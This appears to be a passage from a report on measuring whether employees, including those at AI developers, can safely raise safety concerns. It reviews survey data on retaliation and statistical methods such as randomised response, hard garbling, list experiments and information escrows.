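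Research on procedural justice gives reason to hope that a company can treat people well and still turn them down. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed much of it in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People judge a procedure partly by whether they could speak and whether the decision-maker seemed neutral and treated them with respect. These judgements affect how readily they accept an unwelcome decision. One explanation is that people value having a say because it may improve the result. Lind and Tyler added that respectful treatment shows people they are valued members of the group.

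A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the two explanations. Some participants could give their opinion on their work target before the experimenter set it, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated the procedure fairer than those with no say did.

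This result means that it is useful for an investigator to listen carefully even to a reporter who is mistaken. It also means that a company could raise its scores by holding sympathetic meetings about decisions it has already made. The first question in the table is therefore whether people could explain their concern "before anyone decided".

The research is a limited guide to safety concerns because many of the experiments involved small stakes, and much of the work outside the laboratory concerns decisions about people's own interests, such as pay or a court case. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon is worried about other people's lives. In a 2002 study of the dispute over Elián González, a Cuban boy whom US agents seized from relatives in Miami, Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen found that people with strong moral convictions about the case judged its outcome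 mainly by whether it matched those convictions, and little by how fair they had thought the procedure was beforehand. Some staff who report safety concerns will likewise stay dissatisfied however well the company treats them.

A reporter may also be satisfied even though nobody has removed the danger. In the invented case, a capable investigator might meet the engineer the same day, agree that the test is missing, thank her, and explain that the testing team will run it the following week. She would give high marks on every question at closure, but the team might then forget to run the test before the model is released. The hazard question in the second round might reveal this, but only if she still has access to the log, so someone has to check the files as well.

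A regulator can also act on a concern without the person who reported it finding out. The FCA describes a report that a foreign exchange firm was taking on UK customers before it had authorisation. The FCA raised the matter with the firm, which withdrew its application. The person who sent the report helped to protect customers but may never have learned of it, because the FCA was giving little feedback at the time.

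### People who have left and people without names

A survey sent to work email addresses won't reach people who left after raising a concern, and they may include those who fared worst. The company can ask for a personal email address at the exit interview and pass it to the outside firm that runs the survey. Former employees may also worry that a critical answer would breach a non-disparagement agreement, so the invitation should include the company's written promise not to treat any answer as a breach.

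Of the departing NRC employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% named fear of reprisal as a factor in leaving. But the NRC did not report how many of them had raised a concern.

A survey can reach anonymous reporters only through the channel they used, so it has to be in the case mailbox, ideally on the page where they read the finding. Many will never see it because they don't return to the system. If 11 of 20 reporters are anonymous and only 31% of them return, as at NAVEX's typical client, three or four would come back and the survey would miss the other seven or eight, in addition to anyone who declined to answer.

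A partial solution is to ask anonymous reporters two or three questions on the screen that confirms the report, such as how hard the channel was to find and whether fear delayed the report. They answer before any investigation, so the questions can't cover how it was handled, but this method reaches people who will not return. The form shouldn't ask for team or job title, which could identify them in a small group.

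### Groups too small to publish

Lochbaum appealed against the redactions in the reprisal study, and NRC refused. It argued that few people had used the procedures and many of their names were public, so if the published results showed that "all" or "none" of them felt a certain way, anyone could work out what a particular person had answered. The agency had also promised respondents confidentiality and anonymity, and it thought that releasing the figures would make people less candid in later surveys.

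Lochbaum called this reasoning bogus, because the page has no names and nobody can link an answer to a person. He is right when the answers are mixed, because knowing that two of nine respondents reported harm doesn't reveal which two. But when every respondent reports harm, anyone known to have answered is known to have reported it. Withholding the figures from the public also didn't hide them from respondents' managers, the people most able to retaliate. The NRC acknowledged in its letter that all its staff had access to the unredacted study.

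An AI developer with six safety reports a year would have the same difficulty. It could combine several years and publish nothing until it had, say, ten answers. It could also replace extreme results with a range, such as "more than 80%", so that it never reveals that everyone gave the same answer. Separating upheld from rejected concerns makes each group even smaller, so the outside firm may have to keep that breakdown to itself for some years. Survey methods that hide individual answers add random error, which would be too large for results from six people to be useful.

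With so few people, interviews are probably better than a questionnaire. Someone from outside the company could speak to each reporter, agree with them on what to pass on, and then tell the board that, for instance, investigators keep failing to understand test logs. Before the first interview, the company should put in writing who will see what, and should exclude the reporters' managers.

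## Surveys of the whole workforce

If four engineers noticed the copied test score and only one reported it, the case log and the reporter survey leave out the other three. A workforce survey can reach them, as well as people who noticed nothing but would not know where to take a concern or would not trust the person who received it.

Employees' knowledge of their rights and their trust in the protections against reprisal seem to go together. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, asked about both in 2010. In its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), 74% of employees who said their agency had taught them their rights thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Training may build trust, or people who distrust their agency may be less willing to say it trained them.

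### From noticing to retaliation

A workforce survey needs a series of questions about whether employees noticed a problem in the past year, whether they told anyone and whom, what happened to the problem, and what happened to them. Only people who answer yes to one question can answer the next, so the number of respondents shrinks quickly.

The table applies MSPB's 2010 percentages to an imaginary developer with 1,000 staff, all of whom respond.

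| Question | Who can answer it | Share answering yes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you personally notice wrongdoing in the past 12 months? | All 1,000 staff | 11.1% | 111 |
| Did you tell anyone? | The 111 who noticed | 65% | 72 |
| Did others learn that you were the source? | The 72 who told someone | 42.5% | 31 |
| Did management punish or threaten you for it? | The 31 whose identity became known | 36% | 11 |

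The company could truthfully describe those 11 people as 36% of identified reporters, 15% of all reporters, 10% of those who noticed a problem, or 1.1% of staff, and it would presumably publicize the smallest figure.

Although the survey covers 1,000 people, the 36% is based on the answers of 31, of whom 11 reported retaliation. If two more of the 31 had reported it, the rate would be 42%. As an estimate of the rate among future reporters, 11 out of 31 has a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 55%. A real developer would also get fewer than 1,000 answers. At MSPB's response rate of 58%, the last row would shrink to about six people out of 18.

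Safety concerns make up only a small part of these numbers. Among the federal employees who had noticed wrongdoing, 4.6% said the most serious case was a danger to public health or safety, while 39% named waste in a badly managed programme. At the imaginary company, about five people would have a safety problem in mind. A developer with many safety researchers will probably find more, but it should ask about safety separately, because otherwise most answers will be about expenses and hiring.

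The second row also depends on what counts as telling someone. MSPB let people tick family members, friends and co-workers, so the 65% includes anyone who told only a spouse. Of those who had noticed wrongdoing, 33% told their immediate supervisor and 5% told the agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct. At the imaginary company, that would be 37 people and about six. To measure whether concerns reach someone able to act, an evaluator should calculate the reporting rate from the list of recipients and count people who told only friends as not having reported.

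### Three large series

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US membership organisation, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994 and now covers 42 countries. *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives results from more than 2,800 employees of American for-profit companies in 2023. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those observers reported it, down from 75% in 2017 and 71% in 2020. The rate of perceived retaliation was 49%, lower than in 2020.

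If 46% of employees see misconduct and 64% of those report it, about 29 in every 100 employees have made a report. NAVEX's typical client logs 1.65 reports per 100 employees a year. The gap is large enough to suggest that most of what employees count as reporting never enters a case log, even though the samples differ and several people may report the same incident. MSPB's figures also suggest this, since far more people told a supervisor than an inspector general.

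In 2010, MSPB sent a survey to a random sample of about 72,000 federal employees, and about 42,000 responded. The Board asked whether they had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency, and told them not to count rumours or newspaper stories. In 1992, 17.7% had said yes to the same question, and in 2010, 11.1% did. Among those who said yes, the share who told no one fell from 40% to 35%.

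MSPB has since tracked retaliation with a different question. Its *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 6.5% of respondents to the 2021 survey had seen or experienced retaliation for whistleblowing in the previous two years, down from 14.3% in 2016 and 8.1% in 2010. But the response rate fell from 58% in 2010 to 33% in 2021, and the Board suspects that people working from home during the pandemic had fewer chances to see how officials treated their colleagues. Either change could have lowered the figure even if agencies treated whistleblowers no better.

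England's National Health Service runs a much larger survey. In autumn 2025 it invited more than 1.5 million staff and received 766,285 responses, a 49% response rate (NHS, 2026). The national results cover the 206 NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Every trust has to take part. Analysts weight the answers so that large trusts and unusual mixes of occupations do not distort the totals.

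| Staff who agree that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| They would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.56% | 71.10% |
| The organisation would address such a concern | 56.82% | 55.49% |
| They feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | not given | 60.29% |
| The organisation would address whatever they raised | 49.51% | 47.59% |

*NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), a briefing from the trusts' membership body, NHS Providers, reports that all four figures for 2025 are the lowest on record. The declines are small, but with three-quarters of a million responses, they are unlikely to be due to chance. A change in who responds could still explain some of them.

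These questions measure what staff expect to happen, so even people who have never raised a concern can answer them. The health service's survey can therefore find distrust among staff who stay silent, but it cannot show how often people who speak up face retaliation. Its large sample also allows comparisons between kinds of workplace. Patient Safety Learning, a campaigning charity, points out that 30% of staff at community trusts did not say they felt safe to speak up, compared with 46% at ambulance trusts. Those shares include neutral answers, so they overstate how many staff feel unsafe.

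The results also show that meeting a threshold can depend on how the question is worded. The health service would just pass the Future of Life Institute's 70% threshold on the question about clinical practice and fail it on the one about "anything that concerns me", although the same people answered both. A developer that writes its own question could probably find one that it passes.

### Why people stay silent

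In the public-sector surveys, doubt that anything will change seems to matter at least as much as fear. The share of health service staff who would feel secure raising a clinical concern is almost 16 percentage points higher than the share who expect the organisation to address it, so at least that share of staff would feel secure speaking up but are not confident that the organisation would act.

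MSPB asked federal employees to imagine observing wrongdoing and say which considerations would affect their decision to report it.

| Consideration | Share saying it would matter to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Whether they had enough proof | 74% |
| Whether the problem was serious enough | 58% |
| Belief that nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Harm to relationships with co-workers | 41% |
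| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Not knowing whom to tell | 35% or less |

The top considerations are things an employer can easily change. A company could tell staff that a reasonable suspicion is enough to raise a concern and that investigators will look for the proof. This would help an engineer who has found a blank in a test log but can't show that nobody ran the test.

However, the Board put this question to everyone, including people who had never had to decide, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Ethisphere, a consultancy that assesses corporate ethics programmes, says in *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* that more than 85% of employees expect they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who witness it do. Ethisphere gives fear of retaliation as the main reason. Its annual report, *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee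 Perceptions*, draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, though these are not a random sample of employers.

An older MSPB survey asked whether employees had actually reported misconduct. In 1983, 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it, and the most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. So hypothetical questions do not fully explain the disagreement with Ethisphere. Federal employees are also harder to fire than most staff of private companies, so they may have less to fear.

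AI developers are private companies, and many of their staff have valuable shares at stake, so fear could matter more at these companies than in the civil service. A developer should ask people who noticed a problem and kept quiet to choose their main reason, and list fear and futility as separate answers. Stronger protection against retaliation could help people who fear losing their jobs, but better feedback is more likely to help people who expect a polite reply and no action.

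### Why the retaliation rates differ so much

| Source | What counts | Out of whom | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, US companies, 2023 | Retaliation that employees perceived after reporting | People who reported misconduct | Not stated in the release | 49% |
| MSPB, 2010 | Reprisal or threat of reprisal by management | Reporters whose identity became known | 12 months | 36% |
| MSPB, 2010 | Retaliation seen or experienced in the work unit | Everyone who gave a view | 2 years | 8.1% |
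| MSPB, 2021 | Retaliation seen or experienced in the work unit | Everyone who gave a view | 2 years | 6.5% |

MSPB got both 36% and 8.1% from the same survey. The 8.1% is far lower because MSPB divided by nearly the whole workforce, whereas the 36% is a share of the small group of people who had reported something. Two other differences raise the 8.1% figure. It covers twice as long a period, and it includes observers, so ten colleagues who saw a manager punish one person could add ten to the count.

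ECI's figures imply that about 14 in 100 employees perceived retaliation after reporting something (46% × 64% × 49%), compared with about one in 100 in MSPB's 2010 survey. People reported what they saw at almost the same rate in both surveys (64% and 65%). The largest part of the gap comes from how many people saw something to report. The share who had observed "misconduct" in ECI's survey was four times the share who had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in MSPB's.

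Most of the remaining gap comes from reporters whose identity stayed hidden. MSPB left them out of its 36%. If none of them suffered a reprisal, the rate among all its reporters, which is the figure to compare with ECI's 49%, was about 15%. Some of the remaining difference may be real, but the surveys are 13 years apart and define retaliation differently. ECI's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) describes it as what employees perceive after reporting misconduct, while MSPB asked specifically about reprisals and threats by management.

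Rates can vary widely even within one organisation's surveys. In an earlier edition, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey*, retaliation rates ranged from 29% in China to 74% in India, which also had the highest reporting rate, at 82%. Workplaces differ between countries, but so does people's readiness to call something misconduct or retaliation, or to admit either in a survey.

All these figures measure perceptions. Like a reporter survey sent to work addresses, they also leave out people who lost their jobs, unless the survey goes to recent leavers too. Still, 9% of the federal employees who described a reprisal in 2010 said their agency had fired them. MSPB noted that such people could be in its sample only if they had got their job back or found another federal job.

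An AI developer that wants to compare its own rate with one of these has to use the same question, period and kind of group. Otherwise, a company with a retaliation rate of 8% may be no better than one with a rate of 36%.

### What is known about staff at AI developers

No frontier developer appears to publish a staff survey on raising concerns. Some may run one privately, since employers often ask staff about trust in managers, and the EU's Code of Practice lists anonymous surveys among its example indicators under Measure 8.3.

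AIWI, the group campaigning for published policies, is running an outside survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The core section takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Together they cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early October 2026.

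Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI states that it does not track IP addresses or use cookies, and that it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It also advises people to use a personal device on a private network. These precautions suit people who think their employer might be watching, but they leave AIWI with no staff list to check respondents against.

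AIWI uses four indirect checks instead. It recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. This should catch casual pranksters, but probably not a former employee or a well-informed outsider, and a genuine new recruit might not know the answers to the trivial questions. The checks also seem to conflict with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", because AIWI says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably want that explained before taking the survey.

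AIWI says it will not rank or compare companies, which removes one motive for staff to make their employer look good or bad. But readers of the report may then be unable to tell which developer has a problem, and AIWI will not know either where people skip the question about their employer. AIWI lists a Coventry scholar among the partners in its publication campaign, so the university's involvement is not a fully independent check, although the ethics approval still has some value.

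For now, the only public evidence on these employees' views comes from interviews. AIWI says that many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI also had a reasonably good impression of at least one company.

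These are anecdotes. AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are unlikely to be typical. But the anecdotes suggest questions for a survey. If asking about the procedure feels risky, a low number of enquiries to compliance does not show that staff understand it. And a survey that asks only about dismissal and demotion would miss what the second person feared. In MSPB's 2010 survey, 64% of those who reported reprisal said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, making this the most common form.

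Outsiders may also find it hard to reach staff. According to Koch, the company that sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter did so even though AIWI had offered to help it before and after the campaign's launch. Transformer reports that AIWI had also asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. This is one side's account, and outsiders cannot ask the company for its version because it is unnamed. The company may have objected to how AIWI approached its staff rather than to the subject.

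### Who should run the survey

An employer has the complete staff list, so it can invite everyone, send reminders, calculate a response rate and see whether, say, the safety teams answered less often than the sales teams. But employees have to believe that the company will not trace their answers, and those who have seen it treat someone badly for raising a concern have the most reason to doubt this. A personalised link, which stops anyone from answering twice, also lets whoever runs the survey see who answered.

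An outside group may get franker answers, but only from people who hear about the survey and choose to take part. Suppose 90 employees of a 3,000-person developer respond, and 45 say they kept quiet about a safety problem. If the answers are genuine, at least 45 people stayed silent, and the board should want to know why. But the share of all staff who stayed silent could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%, depending on the other 2,910, so the survey would not show that half of them had.

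Outside surveys are therefore useful for finding out what kinds of problem exist and why people keep quiet, but estimating how common these problems and reasons are requires a staff list. A developer could give its list to an outside body to run the survey, as with a reporter survey. The company should agree to the questions and to publication before it sees any results, because otherwise it could drop a survey whose results reflected badly on it.

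The health service's survey already works somewhat like this. A central body runs it on behalf of NHS England, and trusts cannot opt out or write their own version of the core questions. If six developers of 1,000 staff each did the same and matched the imaginary company's results, they would have 186 identified reporters, 66 of whom had suffered reprisals or threats. The 95% interval for that share would narrow from 19–55% to about 29–43%. The combined figure would not show which of the six was worst, and each company would still have about 31 reporters.

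## Fear of reprisal and survey methods that protect the respondent

Employees who fear reprisal may skip a staff survey or hide what they saw, so the worst workplace can appear to be the safest. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in each of two departments have seen a safety problem. In the first department, everyone answers truthfully, so 20% report a problem. In the second, where people fear reprisal, eight of the 20 ignore the survey, four skip the question, six answer "no" and two answer "yes". The other 80 truthfully answer "no", so two of the 88 people who answered, or about 2%, report a problem. A director comparing these percentages would probably send auditors to the first department.

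*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) looks at an earlier survey that researchers carried out with garment workers in Bangladesh, away from the factories. 20% of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment and 11% sexual harassment, but only 1% and 0%, respectively, said they had experienced it themselves. Several people can witness the same incident, so the figures need not match, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many victims kept quiet.

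### Why a promise of confidentiality may not help

Even an employee who trusts a promise of confidentiality may fear that the company's response will identify her. A company should act on a problem it learns about, and the manager concerned can often infer from its actions that someone complained. Boudreau and colleagues therefore consider leaks inevitable even in a well-governed organisation.

In a team of ten, the answers to a few background questions can identify someone. If a survey asks for seniority and length of service in three bands each, there are nine possible combinations, and several people will probably be alone in theirs. The company can withhold results for small groups, but readers may be able to recover them by subtraction. If it publishes figures for a department of 40 and for 33 of its members, anyone can calculate the figures for the other seven.

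Written comments are even riskier, because a manager who reads his team's messages every day may recognise a favourite phrase or a technical detail that only one person worked on. An AI developer also has the tools to compare a comment with years of internal chat. An outside body can reduce this risk by summarising comments instead of passing on the original wording, though a summary loses some of the detail an investigator would want.

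### Randomised response and list experiments

Statisticians have tried to address fear of reprisal by designing surveys in which an answer proves little or nothing about the person who gave it. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed letting chance choose the statement each person responds to. In a staff survey, each person would spin a pointer that the interviewer cannot see. It would land on "I kept quiet about a safety problem" with probability p, and otherwise on "I did not keep quiet about a safety problem". The person would say only "true" or "false", so the interviewer would not know which statement the answer refers to.

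If t is the true share of people who kept quiet and y is the share who say "true", then:

y = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

t = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p = 0.7 and 68 of 200 staff, or 34%, say "true". The estimate is (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 10%. The formula fails at p = 0.5 because the answers then carry no information.

A simpler version uses a die. People say "yes" if they roll a 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. A third of all answers should then be "yes" by chance, so the estimate is (y − 1/3) / (2/3).

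Both versions are weak because the respondent controls the randomisation. A frightened person who rolls a 1 can still say "no" without anyone knowing. If everyone who wants to look loyal does this, only people who mean "yes" will say it, and the die no longer protects them. Boudreau and colleagues cite research by Chuang and others which found that many people ignore the instructions, mostly when told to give the more sensitive answer.

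In a list experiment, people report only how many statements are true of them. A random half of the staff might see four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week". The other half see the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety problem". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.0, the difference of 0.1 gives an estimate that 10% of staff kept quiet.

Anyone to whom all five statements apply reveals the sensitive one by answering "five", so the survey needs harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person. Respondents can also answer falsely, as they can with the die. A manager could tell his staff to give the lowest number that sounds plausible.

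### Hard garbling

Hard garbling takes the randomisation away from the respondent, because the survey software changes a random share g of the "no" answers to "yes". It never changes a "yes". If y is now the share of answers recorded as "yes", then:

y = t + g × (1 − t)

t = (y − g) / (1 − g)

With 200 staff and g = 0.2, suppose the software records 56 "yes" answers, or 28%. The estimate is (0.28 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 10%. Its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth by chance, is about 4 percentage points:

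√(0.28 × 0.72 / 200) / 0.8 ≈ 0.040

A truthful direct question would have a standard error of about 2 points:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.021

To match that precision, the garbled survey would need about 3.5 times as many respondents.

Much of the extra error comes from not knowing how many answers the software changed. Boudreau and colleagues reduce it by fixing in advance the number of forms that will record "yes" whatever the person says. For 200 staff, the software would randomly mark 40 such forms before anyone answers. If 20 people answer "yes", about four of them will have marked forms, so the total will be close to 20 + 40 − 4 = 56. Only that overlap varies by chance. The drawback is that a total of 41 or more proves that someone answered "yes", which matters if the group is small.

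| Method, with 200 staff and a true share of 10% | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Truthful direct question | 2 points |
| Hard garbling, exactly 40 forms marked | 2.4 points |
| Hard garbling, each "no" changed with probability 0.2 | 4 points |
| Randomised response with a die | 5 points |
| Warner's original method, p = 0.7 | 8 points |
| List experiment, if the counts have a standard deviation of 1 | 14 points |

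Hard garbling gives good but incomplete protection. Of the 56 recorded "yes" answers, about 20 are genuine, so a manager who saw the engineer's recorded "yes" and knew nothing else could be only 36% sure that it was her real answer. The protection is weaker where the problem is more common. If half the staff would truthfully answer "yes", 83% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine. Raising g strengthens the protection but also increases the standard error, which grows to 7 points in the original example at g = 0.5.

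### How garbling weakens a manager's threats

The theory behind hard garbling covers both how an organisation records reports and what it does with them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analysed a game with three players in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), published in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. An employee can report a misbehaving manager to the head of the organisation, who decides whether to intervene. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if the head intervenes.

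Suppose a company audits a release's test log only after someone raises a concern. A manager can then threaten to punish his whole team if an audit happens. If the threat works, nobody reports and no audit happens, so he never has to punish anyone. The threat is effective because the company responds promptly to concerns.

Random audits weaken a manager's threat to punish staff whenever a release is audited. Suppose the company audits half the releases that someone raised a concern about and none of the others. Keeping quiet then lowers an employee's risk of punishment from 50% to zero. If the company also audits a quarter of the releases that nobody raised a concern about, keeping quiet lowers the risk only to 25%, so the punishment would have to be twice as severe to deter her as strongly. To keep the threat believable, the manager would also have to punish his team after a quarter of the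 releases on which it stayed silent, and punishing loyal staff is bad for him.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an organisation should first make its interventions uninformative enough for people to start complaining, and then intervene more often while keeping them equally uninformative. In the audit example, the company might begin by auditing 20% of the releases with a concern and 10% of the others, and later move to 80% and 40%. An audit would remain an equally weak sign of a complaint, because releases with a concern would be twice as likely to be audited at both stages.

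An AI developer would find the first step hard to accept because it leaves most concerns unaudited for a while. When a possibly dangerous model is about to be released, the company should check every serious concern and create the uncertainty through extra random audits. The extra audits cost more, but they might also find problems nobody had noticed. This approach also avoids most of the harm a false accusation could do, since an audit of a test log is not a punishment.

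### Tests in a laboratory and a garment factory

Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested the survey methods in laboratory games in which honest respondents risked retaliation. In Lausanne, 720 students took part in 36 sessions, six for each version of the game (*Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, 2024). Theory predicted that hard garbling would produce more honest reports than direct questions, but that randomised response would not.

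Hard garbling worked better than direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than predicted. Some participants made false accusations, which biased the estimated effects slightly but persistently. In further sessions, participants could learn from what had happened to others, and their behaviour moved closer to what the theory predicted. Randomised response may therefore work in a one-off survey but fail in a company that repeats the survey every year and where staff tell each other what happened. The participants were students who earned about 37 Swiss francs each, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when their careers are at stake.

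Boudreau and colleagues used hard garbling in a survey at a large garment maker in Bangladesh, whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Outside working hours, female interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two plants. They asked the workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

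The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questions or to hard garbling with g = 0.2. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and whether she asked for the worker's team and supervisor. The comparison group got direct questions, no chat, and questions about team and supervisor.

| Type of harassment | Comparison group | Increase from hard garbling | Relative increase | Estimate among all workers asked with garbling |
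|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 7.7% |

The other two measures had much smaller effects. Leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had no detectable effect on reports of threats or sexual harassment, and only a weak effect on reports of physical harassment. Building trust had no clear effect overall and may have reduced reporting by men, perhaps because they found small talk from an unknown woman suspicious. All the workers had received a strong promise of confidentiality, so the low reporting rates in the comparison group also suggest that such a promise achieves little by itself.

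Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 12 percentage points among men but by only 3 among women. Fear or embarrassment evidently suppressed men's answers more than women's. Comparing departments by their answers to a direct question can therefore be misleading, even if their response rates are the same.

The garbling script told workers that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and this assurance, rather than the garbling itself, might have persuaded them to speak. Most workers did seem to understand the method, since only 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Treating every answer from that 9% as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the script had simply made people more trusting, the garbled group should have said "yes"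 to this question more often too, but they were no more likely to do so.

Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this is not conclusive, and suggest testing the same script while guaranteeing only one automatic "yes" in 100. Boudreau (2026) plans a similar but larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, which would compare direct questioning with garbling at a higher and a lower rate among 5,377 workers at three to five Bangladeshi factories. The trial's registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results.

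The experiment also showed that hard garbling depends on people following the procedure. One interviewer understood the rules for entering answers but did not follow them, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of her surveys. The interviewers also heard the workers' real answers, which an online form could avoid.

### Evidence that protection can fail or be unnecessary

Randomised response can make answers less accurate. In nine experiments, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that the method made some people worry that others would take a harmless answer as an admission. The resulting estimates were sometimes lower or less accurate than those from direct questions, and sometimes negative. With the die, for instance, about 67 of 200 people should say "yes" by chance alone, so if only 50 do, the formula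 gives (0.25 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about −12%.

The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way, so the wording of a safety survey matters. A question about keeping quiet about a danger is more likely to suffer from this effect than one about noticing a danger, because staff may be ashamed of having kept quiet. John and colleagues tested a change designed to make respondents worry less about misinterpretation, and it reduced the problem but did not remove it.

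An employee who has seen nothing wrong may dislike hard garbling for the same reason, since the software could record a complaint she did not make. She cannot distort the estimate by refusing to follow an instruction, but she could stop answering. In Bangladesh, everyone who started the survey completed it, and people in the garbled group were no less likely to take part in a second survey two weeks later.

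Indirect methods also did well when checked against an official vote count. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people how they had voted in a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion and compared the estimates with the result. Direct questions underestimated the sensitive vote, while randomised response came closer. However, the voters answered only one survey, so they had little chance to learn to ignore the die used to randomise their answers, and nobody could punish them for those answers as an employer could.

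A more basic objection is that people may not lie often enough to justify these methods. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined 30 years of list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions. The bias from people hiding the truth was typically under 10 percentage points, and close to zero in some subject areas.

This is compatible with the results from Bangladesh, where the increases were all below 5 points. When a problem is rare, though, an increase of a few points can mean that direct questions missed most of the cases. Across all the workers asked directly, 1.9% reported physical harassment, compared with 5.7% of those asked with garbling. If the garbled figure is right, direct questions missed two-thirds of the cases. Serious safety problems that staff keep to themselves are probably rare too, so a developer should care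 about the proportion that a survey misses.

Whether more honest answers justify the extra random error therefore depends on the size of the survey and how many people would lie. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 staff kept quiet about a problem. If hard garbling made all of them answer honestly, it would be more accurate than a direct question when more than about seven of the 20 would lie if asked directly. The list experiment would never be more accurate than the direct question in a survey of this size. Even if all 20 lied, the direct question would give 0%, which is off by 10 percentage points, while the list experiment's typical error is 14 points.

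### Information escrows

A survey produces only totals, so somebody still has to come forward before the company can investigate a particular case. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way to make that easier in *Information Escrows* (2012). A person deposits a report with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until someone else deposits a matching one and then forwards both. This means nobody has to come forward first, and an unmatched report doesn't expose anyone.

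The drawback of escrow is that a report may never be matched by a second one. Suppose four engineers notice the copied test score, and each has a 25% chance of reporting it openly. If they decide independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one reports it. An escrow that needs two reports would have about the same chance of receiving them, 69%, only if it doubled each engineer's chance of reporting to 50%. If only one engineer had noticed the problem, the escrow could never work.

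Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrows would have helped in the factories, because victims seemed isolated. Where one surveyed worker on a team reported sexual harassment, they estimated only an 8% chance that another did too. But that estimate covers only workers who were asked with garbling and gave their team, typically seven per team, while the average team had 53 members. At the estimated harassment rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would have about four victims, so an escrow open to everyone would find more matches than expected from the 8% estimate.

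Requiring several accusations can also make each one less convincing. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a preliminary theoretical paper, models a system that adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, and severely punishes anyone it finds guilty. In the model, offenders' behaviour means that if one witness has seen an offence, another is less likely to have seen one. Witnesses' reports are then very weak evidence of guilt, and offences become frequent. An engineer's report that a test result is missing depends much less on her credibility, because anyone with access can check the log.

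For an AI developer, the main problem is that a warning deposited nine days before the release could sit in escrow until after the model is out. The depositor should therefore be able to set a date on which the escrow forwards the report even without a match. The escrow should also match reports by the release or test concerned, because two engineers may blame different people for the same missing result. Because SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, a report deposited with an outside escrow might not be protected in California until the escrow forwards it to one of them.

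### Choosing a method for an AI developer

Hard garbling suits questions about the whole company or a large department. With 1,000 answers and the same assumptions as before, the standard error is 1.8 points. For a safety department of 40, it is about 9 points, which is too large to be useful. Marking exactly eight of the 40 forms in advance would limit the error from the garbling to about 2.4 points, or roughly one person.

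That approach is unsafe in a team of ten. If two forms are marked and one person genuinely answers "yes", the software would record three "yes" answers four times out of five. A manager who saw the records would then know that at least one of those three people had complained. A developer should therefore set the number of marked forms for the whole department, and should not store or publish results by team.

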